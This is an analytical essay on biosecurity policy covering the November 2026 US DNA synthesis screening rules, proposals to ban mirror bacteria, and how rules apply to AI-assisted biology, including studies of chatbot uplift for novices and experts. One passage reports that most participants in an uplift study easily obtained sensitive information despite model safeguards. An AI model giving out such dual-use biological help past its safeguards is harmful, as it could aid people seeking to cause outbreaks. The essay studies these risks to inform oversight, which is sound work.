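The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved "Adherent Suppliers". The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory.

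CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify. The supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. These records could help investigators trace old orders. The health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of suppliers that qualify.

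| | Guidance from 2010 | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Nobody | Buyers with federal life sciences money | Buyers with federal life sciences money |
| Shortest orders screened | Varied between companies | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Choice of screening tool | Up to the supplier | Up to the supplier | Only tools that NIST has verified |
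| Evidence that a supplier complies | Its own word | Mostly its own word | NIST's tests and a public list |

The 2024 framework would already have introduced the 50-nucleotide threshold in a second stage, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The main change is that NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test both screeners and suppliers. Under the earlier system, a supplier with poor software could attest in good faith that it screened its orders.

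In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points to two other improvements. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reports will no longer depend on a supplier's willingness to expose a customer. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

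Buyers who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the July policy, including immediate loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and liability under the False Claims Act. NIH requires its grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers by 13 July 2027, and benchtop machines by 11 October 2027.

Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy. 王 (2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. His concern is justified, because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST verified screeners late, suppliers could not qualify in time, and laboratories might have few approved suppliers when the deadlines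 arrived.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague. He also expected it to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety staff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to take back old ones. She added that scientists can alter an organism in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. Screening also would not have revealed the natural samples in Reedley, so it can supplement laboratory inspections but not replace them.

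Some of screening's strongest supporters are also unsure how long it will work. Sentinel Bio is a nonprofit that funds screening efforts. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). But it acknowledges that technical advances have already forced it to change its strategy, and that screening may become less robust than it had hoped.

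### Buyers without federal money

The November policy does not bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who buy DNA without federal funds. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but other suppliers have little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than those that screen.

Two bills in Congress address this gap. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Department of Commerce would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test the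 screeners, including against sequences designed with AI. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends, and NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next one.

Legislation has unusually broad support. Large suppliers such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills, partly because a law would also bind their cheaper competitors. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White House officials called in an open letter for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could drive small suppliers out of the market, because large companies can more easily afford to comply. They suggest a wider choice of independent screening services, which would spare small suppliers the cost of building their own systems.

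At the state level, California has had a law on DNA purchases by its public universities since 2022, and legislators there and in New York have introduced broader screening bills. A state can regulate sales within its borders, but a national law would spare suppliers from following several sets of rules.

### Screening in other countries

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which publicly show that they screen. Others may screen without announcing it.

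In most countries, companies that supply dangerous synthetic DNA face legal penalties only under export controls. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that regulators can punish a company for shipping dangerous DNA abroad without a licence. These laws do little about sales to customers in the same country.

The European Commission proposed the strongest alternative in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders from all customers. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. The proposal is not binding until then. Enforcement could vary between member states because each would run its own.

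The UK's DSIT published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The guidance is voluntary and aims to prevent misuse while supporting legitimate research. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

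Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States could spread screening without a treaty. American customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to meet US standards. They estimate that a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry consortium and attested that they screen, although China has no national screening rules.

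That estimate depends on suppliers using the same checks for all their customers. A foreign company could screen only its American orders, unless US law made screening every order a condition of selling to Americans. The November policy does not include that condition.

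## Banning mirror life before anyone can make it

Nobody can yet make mirror life, whereas the restrictions described so far covered experiments that somebody could already do. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might manage it in 10 to 30 years. The US government has refused to pay for it since July 2026, and some biologists who once hoped to build a mirror organism now want everyone to agree not to.

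### Handedness and mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. With a few natural exceptions, living things use only one form of each molecule, building their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA and RNA with right-handed sugars.

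Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. An enzyme that cuts ordinary DNA cannot bind to mirror DNA, much as a right hand does not fit a left glove. For the same reason, the body is slow to break down mirror proteins, so drug developers hope that drugs made from them will last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that such molecules are "not a focus of concern", although they may carry some risk.

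A mirror bacterium would contain the mirror image of every handed molecule in an ordinary bacterium. Its parts would fit one another, so it should live and divide like an ordinary one. Evolution could not produce it, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's handed molecules at once.

### What the experiments show

The case against making mirror bacteria comes mainly from *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the mismatch that makes mirror drugs useful would also protect mirror bacteria from most of their natural enemies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to respond properly to mirror bacteria, they could multiply and kill the host. The same could happen in animals and plants, whose defences also depend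 on handedness.

No one can test this directly without building the organism, so each step relies on a mixture of experiment and inference.

| Claim about a mirror bacterium | Supporting evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| It could feed outside a laboratory | Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness | Whether it would find enough of them and compete with natural bacteria |
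| Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it | Natural enzymes fail to act on mirror DNA | Little, although nobody has tested a whole cell |
| Immune systems would respond weakly | Mirror proteins resist being cut up for recognition and do not reliably trigger antibodies | Whether a whole cell would escape in the same way |
| Most antibiotics would fail | Most antibiotics act on handed targets, and computer simulations suggest few would work | How well the exceptions would work in a patient |
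| It would kill many species and persist worldwide | None that is direct | Nearly everything; the argument relies on comparisons with immune disorders and invasive species |

The chemist Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, is "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist viruses, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). He also predicts that the bacteria would escape the immune system completely or almost completely, but the evidence for this is weaker. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which summarises a September 2025 workshop, reports that it is unclear how well the immune cells that swallow bacteria could engulf or digest a mirror cell. At least one study suggests that some antibodies prefer right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror proteins on a cell's surface,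 but nobody has tested this.

Someone who doubts each step of the argument might still oppose making a mirror bacterium. Suppose one has escaped and, to use invented odds, there is a 50% chance that it could do each of four things: live outdoors, evade immune systems, cause deadly infections and spread around the world. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them together would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The combined chance would be higher because the four partly depend on the same mismatch of handedness.

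At the National Academies workshop, the virologist Michael Imperiale, who had criticised the 2014 funding pause, proposed judging mirror research by asking whether it would clearly benefit humanity and whether a safer method existed. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that these questions were not enough if the experiment could credibly end multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify an experiment that clearly carried that risk. They did not settle how credible the risk has to be to rule out an experiment.

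### Scientists who changed their minds

A comment in *Science* warned in 1992 that ordinary life would be unable to attack mirror organisms, and urged scientists to consider this before making any. Most people who later thought about mirror life expected it to have so little contact with ordinary life that it would be harmless, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. The geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but he signed the 2024 warning about mirror life.

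Governments funded early work on mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European public funders supported related projects. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned such work, and the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

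Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. A wider group of scientists later examined the danger. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said they had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their reasoning but "could not find one", as CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* reports. Two members, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay, changed their minds and came to oppose creating mirror cells, according to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

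In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. The technical report behind it had 24 authors and 299 pages, according to Myers in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*. Most of the 38 had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, synthetic biologists who backed the warning described themselves as passionate defenders of free research and said they did not call for a ban "often or lightly".

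Adamala and colleagues opposed creating mirror bacteria, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and other people could repeat the work without it. The likely benefits were also small, because the main use of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways.

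They recommended that:

- no one should be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should state that they will not support it;
- governments and scientists should prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins;
- governments should consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, and passing further laws;
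- research on individual mirror molecules should face no new restrictions, and most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue.

### From a warning to a funding ban

Scientists spent much of 2025 discussing the warning. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February, participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that summer. There were also meetings in Manchester and at the National Academies in Washington.

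Several US funders promised not to pay for research aimed at mirror life. One of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, explained its decision in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

In July 2025, a draft report by UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Alta Charo, a law professor who had worked on the governance of gene editing, told the National Academies workshop that nothing existed to enforce such a moratorium. In February 2026, Ireland quoted Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. Fady thought a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life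 should be uncontroversial.

In 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of threats to humanity, to 85 seconds to midnight. Mirror life was one of the reasons, according to SBS's *'Existential threat'*. On 9 March that year, the UN Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life*, a brief for the UN Secretary-General. It called for governments to agree on "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible, perhaps through a dedicated global forum.

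The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, has also convened a group to recommend specific policies. Its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, who are a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, the president of the European Research Council, a South African professor of health policy and the president of a Chinese research institute in Shenzhen. Involving a senior Chinese scientist should help, because China has funded mirror biology and a ban that didn't include China would leave a large gap.

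These endorsements are less independent than one might assume from their number. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of 11 of the *Science* article's authors, requested the National Academies workshop and provides Carnegie's secretariat. Two of Carnegie's co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the original warning. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, reports that much of the recent campaign has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. These ties don't make the scientific argument wrong. But WHO's document closely follows the *Science* article and adds no new tests of the danger, so it is better evidence of political support than of scientific confirmation.

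### How far the US ban reaches

The July 2026 policy mentions mirror life only in two identical footnotes. Under these footnotes, the first outcome in the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, making an agent more harmful, "includes creation of mirror organisms". Without them, a researcher could have argued that a mirror bacterium was a new organism and not a more harmful version of an existing one.

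The wording works better for mirror life than for most pathogens. Research counts as DGOF if it "seeks" a listed outcome and could seriously harm society, so a project that openly aims to make a mirror organism is ineligible for federal money even if it has almost no chance of success. Unlike with a flu experiment, reviewers do not have to predict the result.

A project with a different aim, such as building one complicated part of a mirror cell to manufacture drugs, is harder to classify. The ban would probably not apply, even if the result greatly helped someone else make a mirror organism, because the project does not aim to create an organism and a single part has no substantial risk of becoming one. The policy also does not define "mirror organism", so it is unclear whether a cell with some mirror parts would count. Charo warned about this type of omission at the workshop. Early bans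 on human cloning defined cloning so poorly that they also covered laboratory work their drafters had not meant to stop.

The US ban applies only to federal funding. It is unclear whether any government outside the US has made the work illegal. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety has published a comment in which it recognises the possible danger, supports further discussion and sees value in mirror drugs. The Biological Weapons Convention would already forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity. Some policy researchers have suggested using the convention to ban mirror cells altogether.

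### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts research on single mirror molecules, and few people defend making a mirror bacterium, so the dispute is about the steps in between. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, thinks this problem is easier than most. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he points out that there is little overlap between what is useful and what is dangerous.

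Banning only the finished organism would protect the most research, but Oehm argues against drawing a line "just before the final bad outcome" because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, worries about commercial pressure at that stage. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a drug company promising to contain its mirror organism and asking the public to trust it.

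Fady's proposed moratorium would start earlier, with any research that explicitly aims to make progress toward mirror cells. Almost nobody would have to stop work, which makes this the easiest rule to agree on. But it would not stop scientists with other aims from doing work that makes mirror cells possible. According to Noema, the technical report warned that ordinary, well-meaning research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised concerns.

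The most disputed proposal is to stop research at the mirror ribosome. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA. Nobody has made a synthetic one, mirror or ordinary, that works well enough for a living cell. But one laboratory has made parts of a mirror ribosome, according to *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* in Issues in Science and Technology.

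People who want to allow the mirror ribosome say that it could make mirror drugs more easily, without any living cell, and that it would still be far from an organism. Fady would prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce, because anyone who obtained the ribosome or learned how to make it could put it into a cell anyway. A ban on the ribosome itself would be clearer, since inspectors can identify a ribosome more easily than they can determine what someone plans to do with it. But it would hinder drug developers, whereas a ban on the organism would hardly affect them.

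Adamala and colleagues put their strictest limits on complete sets of parts, such as a whole mirror genome or all the proteins a cell needs. BBC Science Focus describes a similar limit for suppliers of synthetic DNA, which could sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but nothing close to a whole genome. Most medical research could continue because it uses much smaller molecules. Someone would still have to decide how many genes to allow and review that number as the technology improved.

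Another approach is to agree on milestones at which work stops until scientists have assessed the evidence. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supported this at the workshop, and the mirror ribosome would be an obvious candidate for a milestone. A temporary stop would be easier for drug developers to accept than a ban, but it would need a stated condition for resuming work. Charo argued that a moratorium without one is a veiled prohibition, citing the 2015 call for "societal consensus" on gene editing. The 2024 warning has a similar weakness because it would lift the ban if "compelling evidence" of safety emerged, without specifying what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

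### Doubts about the danger and the timing

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, does not think mirror bacteria would be catastrophic. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics work regardless of handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant pathogens.

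The animal studies fairly challenge the claim that immune systems would barely notice a mirror bacterium. In a letter responding to the *Science* article, other scientists suggested that the immune system might also recognise mirror glycans as foreign. Glycans are sugar chains on the surfaces of cells that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from invaders. But the evidence on both sides concerns individual molecules, and an immune system might notice a mirror bacterium and still fail to kill it.

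Perrin's argument about antibiotics is stronger for human patients than for the rest of nature. WHO accepts that a few existing drugs would work and that scientists could develop new ones, although bacteria might become resistant. Doctors could treat people in hospitals, but nobody could give antibiotics to every wild animal and plant. The technical report also considered releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria. Hanks quotes its conclusion that the viruses might reduce the bacterial population but had "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

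Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubted that mirror bacteria would survive well in nature and questioned raising the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. His first doubt is reasonable, because a mirror bacterium would have trouble using much of the food that natural bacteria eat. Adamala and colleagues reply that freedom from predators might compensate for this. Neither side has data on how mirror bacteria would compete with natural ones. Despite his doubts, Ellington suggested at the 2025 workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line.

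Some participants at the workshop thought it was too soon to choose safety measures because experts disagreed so widely about the threat. The organisers of another 2025 meeting, which drew more than 125 people, did not want to start with a ban. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes their proposal to treat mirror life as a "learning technology", with rules and public discussion developing alongside the science. This could work for mirror molecules, where a mistake would affect a limited number of people. It is a poor method for a self-replicating organism, because the first serious mistake could cause an uncontrollable outbreak.

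Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asks people who think it is too early to act what signs would show that the time had come. Unless they name such signs, they could keep saying it is too early until a laboratory is close to success. By then, companies and scientists would have invested years in the work and would have more reason to resist a ban.

Even signatories accept that the risk is uncertain. Kay said the group did not have enough information for "a definitive estimate", according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. These experiments don't require a mirror bacterium or anything close to one. Researchers can therefore study the danger under a ban on the organism, unlike those who wanted to know whether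 bird flu could spread between ferrets.

### Easier to agree, harder to maintain

Mirror life is easier to ban than the ferret experiments were because no scientist has a mirror organism, an unpublished paper about one or a team that depends on a grant to study it. In the 2012 influenza pause, leading researchers were asked to interrupt their main work, whereas the call to stop mirror life came partly from scientists who might have made it. They also gave up little in medical benefits, since drug research can continue without the organism.

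The long wait also puts the ban at risk. The US government plans to review its policy at least every four years, so the ban would face two to seven reviews before mirror life became feasible, and any of them could remove the footnotes. The day before the previous policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. The wait of 10 to 30 years is also only an estimate, and *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that AI or another technology could shorten it by speeding up biology.

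Once mirror life is feasible, the ban has to hold indefinitely. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone made mirror life despite the ban, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. To keep that figure below 5%, the yearly chance would have to stay under about 0.17%. A single success could defeat the ban, because the organism could reproduce and others could copy the method.

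Enforcement would also have to cover researchers who have no interest in making mirror life. Chemists are improving mirror molecules for medicine, and biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Both kinds of work can make it easier to create a mirror cell.

At the Geneva debate, a participant asked how the rest of the world could ensure that the few countries able to do this research kept their promises. Two speakers cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, as an agreement that lasted because countries broadly benefited from it. The comparison is encouraging in that drug developers have substitutes for mirror bacteria, as manufacturers did for the banned chemicals. But scientists can detect banned ozone-depleting gases in the air, while a laboratory trying to make a mirror cell would release nothing detectable unless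 it succeeded and mirror cells escaped.

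## Rules for biology done with AI

Mirror life may be decades away, but AI already helps biologists with ordinary organisms, often before anyone enters a laboratory. Most restrictions on dangerous research were written for people who handle organisms, and how well they fit AI depends on the type of tool:

- Chatbots, such as Claude and ChatGPT, answer questions and help people plan experiments.
- Biological design models learn from genetic or protein data and propose new sequences.
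- AI agents can plan a series of experiments and have robots carry them out in an automated laboratory.

### What chatbots add for novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Such tests do not show whether a chatbot would help a beginner do laboratory work.

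Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, practising with a harmless one. The team randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading chatbots of the time, with the safety filters switched off.

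Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The chatbot group also got further through most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

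The chatbots often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show good technique. People with chatbots lost confidence in them over the weeks, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The organisers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not give beginners a virologist's skills, but weak evidence about late-2026 models, which are several generations newer.

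Chatbots made a much bigger difference to written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had 57 participants, only ten of whom did the written and multiple-choice tests.

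The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. These findings are more worrying than Hong's result but don't necessarily conflict with it, since a person may have a workable plan and lack the skill to carry it out.

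The danger also depends on how much of the total risk comes from novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial like Hong's found a fivefold benefit. They associated that result with twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The two figures are consistent if novices account for a quarter of the present risk, because multiplying that quarter by five would double the total. On the same assumption, a 1.4-fold benefit would raise the total by about 10%. This calculation leaves out any help AI gives trained scientists and any increase in the number of people who try.

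### What chatbots add for trained biologists

Someone who already has laboratory skills can use a good plan and is more likely to notice a bad one. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts carry out dangerous laboratory work, so the evidence comes from planning exercises, mostly run by AI companies.

In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with the model than with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable. In June the company concluded that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

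Specialists in biological defence rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The median score in biology was 2, which meant information that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic reports that the model seldom had new ideas, guessed at some important figures and was too optimistic until someone challenged it. Users who knew the subject were more likely to catch these errors.

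Another exercise tested whether AI could replace specialist knowledge. Teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The same AI help would be useful to someone planning an attack.

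The newest results show modest progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a November exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. No group worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed.

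### Models that design sequences

In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that they had used biological design models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, which shows that some AI-designed genomes work without years of trial and error. But bacteriophages of this kind have tiny genomes, and the team started from a well-studied example, so the result does not show that AI could design a virus that spreads among people.

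General-purpose chatbots are now good at this kind of work too. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a task that a biotechnology company had used to assess 57 people from the top of the US job market in AI and biology. The model had to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Its predictions beat those of more than 90% of the people, and its best designs typically beat those of at least three quarters. In a second test, it did better than a standard design model at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly.

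Anthropic considers such skills necessary but not sufficient for designing a dangerous agent. The results also make it harder to regulate biological design models as a separate class, since a rule limited to them would not cover a chatbot that does the same job.

### AI agents in automated laboratories

An automated laboratory could supply the manual skill that Hong's novices lacked. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, reported that they had connected the GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's robots. The model designed batches of experiments, using the results of each to design the next. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it had cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40%.

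That experiment was harmless, and it was well suited to robots because it repeated one type of reaction with different ingredients. Work on a dangerous virus would involve living cells, high containment and many different procedures. There is no good public evidence on whether an agent and an automated laboratory could do such work for a customer with no training.

Regulators could also require these laboratories to check customers and experiments. Their owners know who the customers are, can record every instruction and can refuse a job, much as DNA suppliers can refuse an order. Such a rule would apply to relatively few businesses today, but it would be harder to introduce once robots are cheap enough for any laboratory to own.

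### The exemption for computational work

Under the United States Government policy of July 2026, purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if scientists use it to design new biological agents. Once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, the ordinary rules for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research apply.

| Federally funded project | Position under the July 2026 policy |
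|---|---|
| Training an AI model on virus genomes | Not prohibited |
| The same project with a partner laboratory in a country of concern | Prohibited |
| Designing a more transmissible virus on a computer and going no further | Not prohibited |
| Making that virus | Banned if it is DGOF research; reviewed if it is potential DGOF research |

Computational scientists who apply must still attest that their projects are not DGOF research, because the policy counts bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, as life sciences research. A White House group will also monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy gives it no power to stop a project and no deadline for reporting.

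The exemption is hard to reconcile with another part of the policy, which counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society. A computer file describing a more transmissible virus could be such a hazard. Yet the team could apparently produce the file with federal money and would need a review only if it planned to make the virus.

A scientist has to classify a project before applying for a grant, but an AI agent chooses its later experiments after seeing the results of earlier ones. The scientist's duty to keep evaluating the work should cover those later experiments, provided that someone checks the agent's choices before the robots carry them out.

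### Whether to regulate design or making

The main reason to regulate making an organism rather than designing it is that a design can't infect anyone. Many designs also fail, as most of the bacteriophage genomes did, so a ban on designing would stop a lot of harmless work for each danger it prevented. The same design methods also help scientists develop vaccines and gene therapies. Rules on making are easier to enforce too, because making an organism usually requires materials, equipment and a laboratory, whereas thousands of people can run a design model on rented computers.

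The administration also wants more AI in science. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, which the administration launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI.

The main reason to act earlier is that the designer and the maker may be different people. An American university could design a virus with a federal grant and publish the sequence, and a private laboratory abroad could make it. The US policy would not apply to the foreign laboratory, and nobody could withdraw the published sequence. Editors faced the same problem with the H5N1 papers, but a design model can produce many such results.

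Controls on making dangerous biological agents also have gaps, since US screening rules don't cover every DNA order and some work starts from natural samples rather than ordered DNA.

The government is right to ban making dangerous pathogens rather than designing them on a computer. Banning all computational work on pathogens would greatly harm medicine and be almost impossible to enforce. But that doesn't justify exempting every design from review. Agencies could require a review before a funded team releases a design, dataset or model that would clearly help someone make a pandemic virus. Such a rule would affect few projects, and the review would come before release, which can't be reversed.

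### Leaving dangerous data out

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous biology. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a large design model it released in 2025, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. The protection is limited because Evo 2 is openly available, so other people can change their copies.

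The same approach can work for chatbots. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. These models scored much lower on questions about the subject than models trained on the full data, but did about as well on other tasks. It was also hard to restore the missing knowledge by retraining them, though they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. It is uncertain how well this would work for a much larger model that can infer facts it never read.

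Few developers of design models take such precautions. Epoch AI, a research group, examined about 375 biological models in early 2025 and found safeguards in only 3% of them. Many of the models come from university teams with no staff to assess misuse.

### Tiered access to data and models

Under tiered access, anyone can use ordinary data and models, but only approved people can use the most dangerous ones. In *Science* in February 2026, a group including the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu proposed tiers for biological data, similar to biosafety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new measurements that link a virus's genes to properties such as transmissibility, because a model could learn the most from them. The proposal would not help with data that scientists have already published.

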